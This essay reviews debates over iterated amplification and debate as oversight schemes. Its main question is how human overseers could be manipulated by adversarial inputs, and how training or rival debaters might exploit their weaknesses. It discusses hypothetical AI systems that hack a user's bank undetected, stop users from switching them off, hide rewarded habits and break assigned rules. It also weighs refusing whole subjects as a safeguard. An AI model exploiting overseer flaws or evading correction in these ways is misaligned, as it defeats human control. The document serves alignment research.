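If an overseer can read only a finite set of inputs, developers could in principle show the overseer every input, record the replies, and use that lookup table instead of the person. A commenter on Wei Dai's post notes that if the overseer's replies vary, developers could capture the variation by asking each question several times. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

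This is a good reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth group would think like a group of people. But a table would also be much easier to secure than a person. Developers could inspect every reply and remove the bad ones before anyone used the system. Attackers could choose which entries the system looked up, but they couldn't add new ones.

At 30 seconds an entry, filling a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years, a huge but possible project, while nobody could fill a table of 10³⁰. Each reply would also have to come from an overseer in a fresh state, because a person who had read an attack might spoil every later entry.

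The overseers could prepare for as long as they liked. Another comment under Wei Dai's post suggests training them in AI safety, writing a manual on how to behave corrigibly, and having red teams look for questions that might cause them to make mistakes. The overseers could therefore put a lot of careful thought into a reply, even if the question was only a few words long.

The limit has to apply to everything an overseer reads in one sitting. A harmless question followed by two harmless replies could add up to an attack, since Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages. If each of the three messages came from its own set of 10⁸, there would be 10²⁴ possible combinations, or about 80 bits. Keeping the total to 10⁸ would leave only about 464 options for each message. This is a much tighter limit than ten words of English suggests, and every extra reply tightens it further.

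### Whether random tests say anything about deliberate attacks

Attackers don't pick their questions at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a study of how to find catastrophic failures in trained agents, compares a naive adversary, which tries random starting conditions until the agent fails, with a more efficient one, which can first learn from records of the agent's training, including which conditions made earlier versions fail.

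*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives direct evidence that random testing can miss failures that a more systematic search finds. It studied agents whose failures were collisions, and compared random sampling with formal verification, which uses mathematics to check whole regions of possible inputs at once. Verification found dangerous inputs that extensive sampling had missed, and every model had some. Sampling close to these inputs then found more failures.

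Nobody can formally verify a person, so these results don't show how easy it would be to attack a human overseer. But amplification trains models to imitate overseers. An attacker who got hold of such a model could search for inputs that mislead it and then try them on the person.

How much this matters depends on which inputs the attacker can show the overseer. If testers have correctly checked every input the overseer is allowed to read, even a very capable attacker will find no attack among them, but if they have checked only a sample, the attacker can look for one they missed.

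If overseers can also read complex questions, random tests offer very little reassurance. An attack with a complexity of 60 bits would take about 10¹⁸ random draws to find, but someone who understood the overseer well might write it in an afternoon. Christiano's estimate allows for a thousandfold gain, or 10 bits, from a little selection pressure. A determined attacker could presumably gain far more, and we can't tell from the argument how much.

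The argument is therefore strongest for an overseer who reads only from a short list that people have checked in full. It is much weaker for one who reads whatever the breakdown produces, because an attacker can choose inputs that don't break down well. The group could refuse any question that didn't fit the list, but would then refuse a lot of ordinary work.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post asked him at what size an input becomes dangerous. Christiano replied, without giving a figure, that there are many reasons to consider an input safe and that his essay had suggested relying on simplicity. Developers might trust a longer message because of who wrote it, for example, but they would then need a separate argument for trusting the writer.

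## The objection that small questions discard what the overseer knows

An overseer who reads only short, checked questions may be hard to attack, but may also know too little to be useful. Wei Dai made this objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, and Christiano answered him at length in the comments. Christiano had already accepted that a group working this way would lose some skills, but Dai argued that it would also lose the skills that keep it safe.

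### Knowledge that works only on whole sentences

Dai's example is translation. Someone who has read thousands of French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new one, but they can't explain how. What they learned is stored in the connections of their brain, a large neural network, and they can use it only when given the kind of input they learned from, a whole sentence in context. If each overseer sees only a word or two, nobody in the group can use this knowledge. Christiano agreed that translations would get worse. He wrote that after enough rounds, the group might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary.

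A group that is bad at French could still be safe, but Dai thinks people understand requests, and stay helpful while carrying them out, much as they translate. Suppose a user writes, "Do whatever it takes to get my brother out of the flat by Friday." Almost anyone who reads the whole message knows that the user isn't asking for threats. An overseer who learns only that there is a deadline, [a], and that the user will accept any means, [b], might not realize that threats are ruled out.

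Dai expects such overseers to be too literal without noticing it. People with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings, so they don't know when to ask for clarification.

He also described what he does when he tries to be helpful while leaving someone in control. He forms a picture of the person from what he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. He then looks for an action that respects both the request and the person's values, and above all keeps the person in control. He can't say how he builds the picture or weighs the considerations, so he couldn't write the process down as instructions for people who see only fragments.

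### Large pieces corrupt and small pieces lose the knowledge

If developers show overseers only small pieces of a task, the overseers can't use much of what they know, but a larger piece may be an attack.

Christiano proposed letting the group learn the missing skills from outside sources. It could study books and recordings or ask human experts, and developers could then distill what it learned into a memory for the trained model. The group would have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks. Christiano hoped that this would at least keep those risks separate from the problem of training the agent.

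Dai replied first that if the overseers do little besides follow literal instructions, it isn't clear why developers should use them, when ordinary machine learning could be applied to the same sources. His second reply was that the outside experts are people too. Large questions might corrupt them and small questions won't draw out what they know, so they face the same dilemma as the overseers. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he couldn't see how.

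The second reply is stronger, though a corrupted expert should do less harm than a corrupted overseer, because the group can treat the expert's answer as evidence and compare it with others. The group would still have to judge that evidence with whatever understanding it has left. It might manage this for a French verb, where several dictionaries agree, but it would have more trouble with advice about what a user would find unacceptable.

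### Trying to help and being good at it

Much of the exchange was about what counts as a failure of corrigibility. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money. The AI doesn't know that he would object to hacking, so it hacks into his bank without anyone noticing. Christiano called this a mistake, and one easy enough to avoid that a competent system probably would. He would call the behavior incorrigible only if the AI avoided detection because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. An AI can fail in that way only deliberately, which makes him more hopeful that developers can rule it out.

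Christiano can tolerate mistakes because, as he argues in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, an AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. If the AI is corrigible, it will therefore help people correct it, and will try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that systems that start anywhere near the right behavior tend to move closer to it. On this view, an overseer with few skills is a good enough starting point, provided that the group gets better at understanding users as it grows and doesn't start working against them.

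Dai pointed out that *Corrigibility* had set a higher standard. It describes corrigible systems as helping people make better decisions, clarify their preferences and stay in effective control of their resources, which all seem to require understanding a person about as well as another human would. Christiano replied that he had meant a system that helps to the best of its abilities. He admitted that the essay was unclear and that he still had no simple definition. Dai added a note to his post saying that he and Christiano used "corrigible" differently. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

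Saunders suggested separating "intent corrigibility", which means never aiming at a bad outcome, from "consequence corrigibility", which means being competent enough to keep people in control. He thought amplification needed to guarantee intent corrigibility in every case, but consequence corrigibility only on average. Overseers who read a lot might be competent but turn against the user. If they read very little, they might lose control of events despite meaning well. He didn't know whether any amount of reading in between would be good enough for both kinds of corrigibility.

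This distinction answers Dai's conclusion if trying to help is much simpler than helping. It doesn't remove his practical worry that an AI with a poor understanding of users must either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect the danger.

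Another participant, zhukeepa, thought that an AI given broad, open-ended tasks would by default cause a catastrophe through an innocent misunderstanding, unless it generalized from its experience as people do. Christiano thought such catastrophes would be quite rare. Neither had data, and how serious Dai's objection seems depends largely on how likely one thinks these catastrophes are.

### Are the overseers only "human transistors"?

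Saunders had hoped that, with enough training, overseers could find an ambiguity even from tiny questions. Dai asked what this training could consist of. If overseers can't use their natural ability to understand people, they must be following a mechanical procedure, and Dai compared them to "human transistors". Anyone who could write that procedure could run it on a computer without the people.

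Christiano's main reason to go ahead anyway was that amplification could turn a procedure that might work but be hopelessly slow into a fast model. He also thought that people restricted to small inputs could still express far more than a hand-written program. Dai pointed out that the first reason doesn't require a human overseer. Christiano didn't dispute this, and put the chance of ending up with an explicit procedure of this kind at about 50%, assuming that amplification works.

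That is a large concession for a scheme meant to protect a human overseer. If developers can write down good reasoning explicitly, there may be no human judgment left to attack. Otherwise they still need people, and Dai's worry applies to people who see only fragments of a problem.

They also argued over how a group would translate. Dai knew only one way for it to match the best translation software, which was for people to carry out the software's calculations by hand, ignoring everything they knew about either language. Christiano suggested turning the text into a representation of its meaning, and then turning that into the other language. Overseers would use their knowledge of words and of the world a little at a time, asking whether a phrase was an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and where similar phrases appeared in a database.

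Dai tested this with a subtly ambiguous sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in a man's class couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. Christiano applied meta-execution's usual splitting procedure and divided the sentence after "class", which produced the reading that particular children were restless. He took the other reading to be that undisciplined children in the class tended to be restless, and said his procedure would have to go much deeper to find it. He wasn't sure it could do so without searching a very large database or checking nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with this one.

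The example partly supports both Christiano and Dai. Christiano showed that overseers who see small pieces can do real linguistic work, so they aren't merely transistors. But as Dai had predicted, the procedure missed a second meaning until someone who had read the whole sentence pointed out that there was one.

Dai then objected that a group that translates through explicit grammar has to master linguistics first. In 2018, machine learning could learn to translate but not to do linguistics. Today's language models can both translate and discuss grammar, so the example is dated, but explicit reasoning about a task could still be harder to learn than the task itself. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on amplification.

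### Settling an image dispute with one pixel

Christiano's best evidence that small pieces can be enough came from a game, which Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in an image that the judge can't see. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defend this by saying the two lines separating the left ear from the background meet at 60 degrees. They keep making simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at.

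Christiano had played three rounds and believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that amplification could classify images too, by following the same tree of claims, working up from the pixels.

A judge who sees one pixel can settle a dispute about a whole image because the debaters decide which pixel matters. If each exchange narrowed the dispute to a quarter of the previous area, ten exchanges would narrow it from about a million pixels to one. A group using amplification has no opposing debaters to choose which part to examine, so it would have to work through many of the smaller questions or learn to predict their answers.

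A commenter on Saunders's post replied that the game works only for categories whose differences the judge can explicitly understand. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike without being able to say how they differ. An honest debater may then have no simpler claim to offer. The debater could list measurements, but the judge would need a reason to believe those measurements identified one person and not the other.

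Three rounds among people who know each other are also very little evidence. Cats are a fairly easy case, because everyone can name their features. Judging whether a user would feel manipulated by a plan seems closer to recognizing a face.

Saunders thought that a group might recover much of the lost performance by searching through possible answers, but that the AI would then no longer learn to reason from humans. Humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that. Arguments that amplification is safe because it copies ordinary human common sense therefore don't apply to the version that Christiano considers most secure.

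### Universality, and who decides whether a group has it

More copies can make up for lost skills only if the restricted overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies can understand whatever any comparable computation understands. Otherwise, the group's abilities stop improving at some point, however many copies are added. Such a group would also be an unsafe judge. For example, an AI might design a computer with a hidden backdoor, and a group that couldn't understand the design would approve it.

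In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define this. Let E₁ stand for the group's estimates, E₂ for those of some other computation, and E for those of an evaluator who is comparing the two. The group's beliefs "dominate" the other computation's if, for any bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

where Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of estimates. In words, the evaluator goes with the group whatever they learn about how the two disagree. If the group says there is a 70% chance that a design has a backdoor and the other computation says 20%, the evaluator believes 70%. The group is universal if this holds for every computation, with the group allowed to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it is up against.

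Whether a group counts as universal depends on who evaluates it. An evaluator who knows French won't defer to a group that doesn't, so a universal group must know everything its evaluator knows. A restricted group is therefore not universal for any ordinary person, because it lacks some of what that person knows.

In response, Christiano proposes evaluating the group from a viewpoint that has lost the same knowledge. But someone then has to decide whether this poorer viewpoint is good enough to rely on. He admits that this risks "begging the question", and says it is "probably OK, but it's definitely subtle".

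A commenter objected that it makes sense not to trust a viewpoint poorer than one's own, and that Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise. Christiano replied with a hypothetical in which he convinces someone that they would expect an AI to turn out well if they didn't know much chemistry. He thinks they should be pretty happy with that. The AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have seen coming, but he thinks they shouldn't expect a safety problem overall.

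This is reasonable for chemistry, because a person who knows no chemistry can still tell when an AI is deceiving them or taking control. But Dai's objection is about losing the knowledge people use to notice deception or a loss of control. From a viewpoint without that knowledge, an AI that had quietly taken over might look helpful. Christiano himself called the dependence on a viewpoint a flaw in the definition, and expected to replace the definition before anyone built a system that relied on it.

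### Safe members in an unsafe group

Even if every overseer keeps enough knowledge and reads nothing harmful, the group may still behave badly. Christiano raised this objection himself, telling Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He hopes to show that each round of amplification preserves good behavior, but he doesn't think this follows automatically.

His example was the pair of innocuous subquestions about what the user wants and which behavior best fits the user's values. Dai and Saunders both found the example confusing, and the discussion that followed shows how hard it is to word a safe question.

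Suppose the group thinks there is a 90% chance that a user wants to sell their house. Selling gains 10 points if they do and loses 50 if they don't, while asking them first loses 1. Selling at once is worth 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), and asking first is worth 8 (0.9 × 10 − 1). If the first answer is only that the user wants to sell, without the probability, the group will respond to the second question by selling without asking.

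Dai had assumed that the first answer would include the group's uncertainty, in which case the group would ask the user. Christiano replied that the group also has to remember that it is dealing with the user's values and not its own, and to reject any step that would stop the user from interfering. A group that wanted only the highest score might consult the user about the house and still make sure that the user couldn't switch the group off.

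His preferred question was roughly "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" Similarly, overseers should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, not just the fastest way. Alternatively, they could ask about the drawbacks of each method while they are still working out the answer. He thought a group could probably carry this concern through a whole computation, but he wasn't sure, and he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

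Dai's objection makes this problem harder because an overseer can reject a step that disables the user only if they can see that it does so. With small enough questions, they might see only an instruction to replace [a] with [b]. Another commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* worried that a group working from questions this small would approve deceptive actions that an ordinary person would recognize at once. They suggested a test in which a malicious expert recommends such actions in a simulated environment and the group has to catch them all. The reply was that there were no plans to run it.

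The basin of attraction offers only partial protection. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that a group whose values drift slightly will try to correct the drift, as long as it is still corrigible. That helps with gradual change, but not when a group's second question has already turned it toward the wrong goal.

### Why meta-execution can't work alone

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. He doesn't explain why in the note, in his exchange with Dai, or in his essay on universality.

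The exchange contains one possible reason. Dai asked how a group would predict a property of a molecule. A trained model might find a shortcut, while overseers reasoning explicitly would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, or invent quantum mechanics if they didn't know any. Christiano answered that the group should find the same shortcut as the trained model, even if nobody could explain why it worked. He compared this to working out what a random circuit of 20 gates sealed in a black box does, where at some point the only option is to guess and check.

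Meta-execution by itself splits up reasoning that people can follow, so it does not work on a shortcut that nobody understands. A group that used only this method would fall behind ordinary machine learning. To keep up, it would need another way to find such shortcuts and check that they were safe. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that he is much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about AI systems that design new ones. He considers giving HCH tools for inspecting a trained network, but expects even this to need further ideas. This is consistent with the note, but he never says that this is why he changed his mind.

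### What Dai has said since

Dai still doubts Christiano's attempts to fix amplification. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists the problems in AI risk that Dai has tried to make clearer to himself and others, including corrigibility, iterated amplification, and the manipulation of humans by AI, whether intended or not. When a reader asked who else had made progress on these problems, Dai said that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems Dai had raised about amplification and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". He didn't say which solutions he meant or why he doubts them.

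Dai has also come to see protection from manipulation as a much larger problem. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works. Judging by progress in comparable fields, he thinks this could take at least several decades. Christiano lacked such an account of good reasoning in 2016, when he couldn't say whether an argument that survives every level of scrutiny should count as an attack.

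## The case for avoiding attacks instead of withstanding them

If protecting overseers from manipulation takes decades of philosophy, it may be easier to keep them from encountering it often. Around the time of the 2016 proposal, Wei Dai told Christiano he hoped that controlling AI would not require robustness to adversarial inputs, meaning the ability to behave well even on inputs designed to cause failure.

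### Which adversaries matter

Christiano answered that this depends on the adversary. He would be happy with a system that could withstand any attacker no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A much smarter attacker could probably get in some other way, just as a powerful enough one can always break a system's physical security. He objected to ordinary security holes because an attacker can use them without being much smarter than the defender.

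Dai didn't see how to achieve even this. The only ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure or to find and fix its holes before an attacker did. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seems very hard to write. And people can't expect to find every hole that a smarter attacker would find. Christiano thought the only serious candidate was adversarial training, in which red teams look for inputs that make a system fail and developers train the system on them. But a human judge would have to teach the red teams which failures are catastrophic, and Dai expected that the judge couldn't recognize some of them.

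In his last reply, Christiano said he wanted a system that would very probably behave well on inputs from any source that is "sufficiently easy to sample from". This goal doesn't mention the attacker's intelligence. A hostile AI could be such a source, but so could a customer or the group's own research. This leaves room for a weaker version of Dai's hope, in which an overseer with a terrible weakness could still be safe if none of the sources that reach them is likely to produce the input that triggers it. Developers control one of these sources, because the training method determines which answers the overseer judges.

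### Copying overseers and seeking their approval

Imitation looks like the safest training method. A model that imitates its overseers may inherit their weaknesses, but training doesn't reward it for triggering them. Reinforcement learning on the overseers' approval does, and the model has to stumble only a few times on a bad answer that wins approval before training starts to favor that answer.

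The research nonprofit FAR AI used this difference to compare training methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It considered a main system that developers want to train and a helper model they use to train or check it, such as a model of the human overseer. It rated the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ratings are subjective and date from March 2023.

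| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a model of human approval | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and other schemes for assisting overseers | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification trained by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing or inspecting a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

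Imitation gets a low rating because the worst likely result of pushing it too far is that the model copies its examples too closely. Imitation alone can't take a model much beyond human performance, but amplification can. FAR AI thinks amplification also steers away from attacks, since a copy of the model that is trying to get a good answer has a reason not to ask the other copies questions that would make them fail. But the copies can identify their own weak points, so they would be good at exploiting each other if one of them went wrong.

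FAR AI doubts that developers can simply remove the weak points. It estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. Part of its evidence came from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

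KataGo improves its play by searching through possible moves, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares to amplification. Searching 32 positions was enough for KataGo to defeat an early attacker that had won 99% of games against it without search. But a later attacker won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, about 5,000 times as many as it needs to be strongly superhuman. This suggests that amplification won't remove weaknesses by itself. It also supports the case for avoiding attacks, because a program can play very well against ordinary opponents and still lose to one trained to beat it.

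Watching the model for hostile plans may not be enough either. In a later discussion of how to reward AI systems, a commenter pointed out that the attack could come from the training process. The way a model thinks about something unrelated might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high reward. Training would then reinforce that way of thinking, even though the model never planned to mislead anyone.

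Another participant suggested keeping every version of the model, finding the last one that passes inspection and retraining from there. If faults persist once they appear, a binary search would find that version among 1,000 in about ten inspections. The approach requires training to change the model gradually, and the participant doubted that future methods would. The inspector would also have to recognize the flaw, and Dai had worried that red teams might not.

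### Why Christiano doesn't rely on imitation

Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for distillation, even though imitation seems much safer. Christiano's main reason is that an amplified overseer will eventually do things that the model can't, and copying them as closely as possible may then give poor results. A model that imitated an expert's review of a long contract might reproduce the expert's confident tone without doing the expert's checks. Reinforcement learning would instead reward the best review that the model could write. A commenter suggested that overseers could simplify their work for the model, as teachers do for children, and make it harder until the model stopped learning. That might preserve the safety of imitation, but it could be slow.

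Christiano agreed that reinforcement learning might exploit a weakness in the overseer, and suggested penalizing the model for drifting too far from an imitation of the overseer. Suppose that the imitation would give a certain misleading answer with probability p, and that overseers score this answer s points above all the others. With a penalty of weight β, the best-trained model gives the answer with probability

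p × e^(s/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(s/β))

If p is one in a million and s is 2, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the answer's probability below 0.01%. A penalty of 0.2 lets it rise to about 2%, and a penalty of 0.1 to 99.8%. A strong enough penalty can therefore suppress rare attacks, but it also limits how much the model can learn from good answers that it would rarely have given.

Christiano was more concerned that developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. A deployed system will often need to generate many actions and choose the one that scores highest, because this works well and competitors will do it. If one candidate in a million triggers a flaw in the scoring, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of including one, and a search of 10 million will almost certainly include one. Amplification is itself also a kind of search, since it combines the efforts of many people looking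 for good answers.

The commenter replied that a search run by an overseer should be safer than one built into training, because the overseer knows the situation and can choose how many candidates to consider and how to avoid generating dangerous ones. The reply is sensible for modest searches, but it doesn't help much with problems that need a massive search. Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification.

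### When only the model of the overseer is weak

A critic raised a different objection to FAR AI's high rating for reinforcement learning, arguing that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep giving feedback during training. The AI system might learn to exploit the reward model with, for example, long answers full of irrelevant references. People would then rate these answers badly, and developers would update the reward model. The reward model would still have other weaknesses, but it only has to score accurately the kinds of answers that the system currently gives.

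On this view, a weak reward model makes training less efficient, because developers need more human ratings to correct it. The critic thought that larger models were learning more from each rating, so this inefficiency should shrink. Some methods also skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on people's choices.

A defender of FAR AI's position accepted much of this but thought it could take an enormous amount of work. If people had to correct most of the exploits one by one, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate everything. It was also unclear whether people could rate outputs quickly enough to keep up. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason, gave similar reasons for not using a learned reward model. They found that such a model might be exploited in large-scale training and that retraining it would take extra resources.

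The defender also worried that even a temporary mistake could do lasting damage. If training rewards a harmful habit for a while and then punishes it, the system may learn to hide the habit instead of losing it. One remedy would be to roll the system back to an earlier version whenever people found an exploit, correct the reward model, and resume training from there. The final system would never have received a reward for that exploit, though training would take longer.

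The critic's argument is fairly convincing about the reward model, but the human overseer can still be misled. Each correction depends on a person seeing that an answer is bad. The critic said that people would still need to be robust to the AI, and called this a very different problem.

### Keeping the group away from dangerous questions

Even with a safe training method, a large group could find harmful text through its own research. A philosophy student who examined this problem for HCH in 2022 considered it real but manageable. Political ideologies have persuaded some people to abandon their old goals, but developers could copy a level-headed person and warn that person about such arguments. The student was more worried about credible threats, which might sway even a careful person, and about strange text that no human would think of writing.

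The student's main safeguard was to avoid "alien" search processes, such as a program that tries every possible string of text or every possible model of the world. People have been thinking and writing for thousands of years and have produced few texts that reliably corrupt a careful reader, so human thought seems an inefficient way to find them. Computer searches have no such track record. A group that did its research much as people do could therefore investigate a lot without much risk.

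Developers would put this rule and others in a rulebook for the person they copy. The person might also have to refuse political questions and questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, where the student expected to find the most troubling threats. If Q is the set of questions and A the set of ordinary answers, the rulebook changes the function that the model learns from

f: Q → A

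to

f′: Q → A ∪ {"I can't answer this safely"}

The rules can exclude whole subjects, so nobody needs to identify each dangerous question. The student also suggested limiting how much text copies could send each other, and having some copies check the records of others for signs of corruption and remove any corrupted copies. Checking every copy would roughly double the group's work.

Such safeguards would arguably keep working as the group grew. A larger group will encounter more harmful text, but it will also have more computing power for finding and containing it, and deliberate effort should use that power more efficiently than accidents do. The student attributed this intuition to Christiano and found it persuasive. The argument is much less reassuring if somebody is attacking the group, because the attacker's effort is deliberate too.

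### Patterns that sustain themselves

Another commenter thought these failures should not be compared to deliberate attacks. The weaknesses that such attacks exploit are almost impossible to remove, but they may not matter much if no powerful adversary is searching for them. The commenter was more worried about attractors, which are patterns that a system tends to fall into and return to. In a tree of overseers, one person might read a sad message and write a sad reply, which would make the next person write another. Ordinary human reactions would keep this pattern going even without an adversary.

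An attractor has to recover from small copying errors. A sequence of flashing lights that made people pass it on would be a poor attractor, because a small error could stop it from working. If each copy had a 90% chance of working, only about 0.5% of chains would survive 50 steps. Sadness is less fragile, since a slightly different sad message still makes people sad. The commenter therefore expected strong attractors to look like exaggerated versions of normal human behavior.

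How much attractors matter depends on the depth of the tree and how quickly a pattern takes hold. Suppose people write a gloomy message 1% of the time after reading an ordinary one and 95% of the time after reading a gloomy one. Starting from an ordinary message, about 8% of messages will be gloomy after ten steps and 16% after 50, and the share will never rise much above that. This much gloom would be a nuisance, but a more persistent pattern could take over most of a deep tree. Attractors can also be good, as when careful answers encourage other people to be careful.

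People's moods also affect their later moods, but a tree of copies has less to interrupt the pattern because every member has the same temperament and gets only a short message from the last. Changing the group can remove an attractor, so developers might use several kinds of people or give them different instructions. They could also use a research team with its own rules and tools instead of a single person. The student thought such a team might be more robust, and came to see attractors as an important part of the problem.

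Avoiding computer searches would not prevent a pattern like this, because people would produce every message in the usual way. A rulebook could help if its writers knew which patterns to look for. Narrow channels might help with some patterns and worsen others, since a short message can easily convey a mood but may leave out the details that would have corrected it.

### Overseers who break the rules, and attackers who ignore them

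A rulebook protects the group only if the model follows it in situations that its training didn't cover. A commenter on the student's proposal pointed out that the person in training might never have had a strong reason to break the rules, so two models could learn to obey them equally well in training and then behave differently when such a reason came up. The student agreed that a model would have difficulty inferring the right behavior in these cases, and said the proposal assumed developers already had very powerful tools for inspecting models.

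The commenter's deeper objection was that a faithful copy of a good person won't always do the assigned task. Suppose someone asks a copy for the capital of France, but the copy knows that replying "42" would save the world. A decent person would reply "42", and so would an accurate copy. If developers blocked that reply, the copy would still have a reason to send the message and might look for another way. The student had imagined a meek research assistant that would work on whatever people asked, even if they asked the wrong questions. But a model that imitates a human will be meek only when the human would be, and the commenter had seen no argument that amplification would produce anything meeker.

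This could become a problem suddenly. A copy doing routine research has no reason to depart from its instructions, but it may have a very strong one if it realizes that its next answer could lead to a world-changing technology. The rules would then be most likely to fail on the work people most wanted the group's help with.

Refusing dangerous subjects has a more obvious drawback. Another commenter asked whether people would have to give up on AI help with moral and social progress, which is hard to separate from politics. The student thought they would, at least at first, because people reason so badly about politics. The group could concentrate on designing a better AI system, which could help with politics later. Decision theory is harder to postpone. The student expected the group to need some of it to finish the work on AI safety and hoped it could avoid the most dangerous parts, but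 admitted that this answer was inadequate. Rivals might also force such questions on people by making threats or offering deals.

The same commenter raised what seems to me the hardest objection to avoidance.

A hostile AI outside the group doesn't have to follow the group's rules about search, so it could run a search the rules forbid and send in a message that looks harmless but sets off an attack deeper in the tree. The student replied that the proposal assumed attackers with AI tools couldn't yet send messages to the group.

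*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that developers could try to avoid attacks by training a vulnerable system on a network with no outside connections, or by letting only a short list of people use it. Neither measure protects a helper from the system it is helping to train, because the two have to interact. Isolation could still suit a small research team that chooses its own questions and reading material, but not a shop's automated assistant, which has to read whatever customers send.

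## The case for letting a rival AI expose the manipulation

Developers can't keep out some text, such as a customer's message. Debate would let the overseer, acting as judge, read that text while a rival AI system tries to expose any manipulation in it.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that the judge can see is wrong. Experiments are needed to tell whether the claim holds in a particular setting, but it does hold in some mathematical examples.

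Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than there are. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Alice's two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong half to split next. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect play, debates like this can settle any question that a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time.

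The judge in this proof is a short computation that always gets the last step right. A human judge might get it wrong, since belief bias could lead them to reject a premise that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited in practice only by how capable the debaters are, but they don't know whether people reach that level. They also need the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Running the same model on both sides should keep them evenly matched.

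### How an honest debater could protect the judge

A hostile AI might use text alone to persuade a person to do something dangerous. Irving and colleagues accept this but think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. They would keep each statement short, so that an attack would take several and the opposing AI could win the debate by pointing it out before it succeeded.

The opponent may be able to warn the judge before the harmful part appears. When an answer is too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report, the debaters reveal only small pieces of it. If one debater writes a harmful report, the other can explain the danger while most of the report stays hidden. Developers can also tell judges to penalize misleading behavior that the other side exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

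Exposure works best on tricks that the judge can recognize once someone explains them. When the judge has a mistaken belief, it may be easier to avoid the subject. If a judge trusts confident witnesses too much, for example, an honest debater could rely on bank records instead. But the liar can still bring in a confident witness, and the honest debater then has to persuade a judge who believes otherwise that confidence is poor evidence.

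*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. A dishonest debater would presumably want to block questions that might expose it, so the rules would have to limit how much each debater can block.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

If judges make few mistakes, debaters will rarely come across a random one, and Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over the course of training. A systematic error, by contrast, is one the judge makes every time on a given question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to such errors.

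Suppose a judge is systematically wrong on 0.1% of questions, and a debater can steer the debate toward any one of 5,000 independent questions. The chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

If a judge is wrong on 0.1% of questions and the errors are independent, a debater who can choose among 100 questions has about a 10% chance of finding one the judge gets wrong. Real questions aren't independent, but this may not make the judge any safer. If all the judge's errors fall within one subject that accounts for 1% of questions, the judge is wrong on 10% of questions in that subject, and a debater who can choose among 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of finding an error to exploit.

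The debater still has to find an error the judge will make, and that error may not favor the debater's side. But training rewards debaters for winning, so training acts as a search for errors that do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in research done by AI agents, where the mistakes that remain after optimization tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

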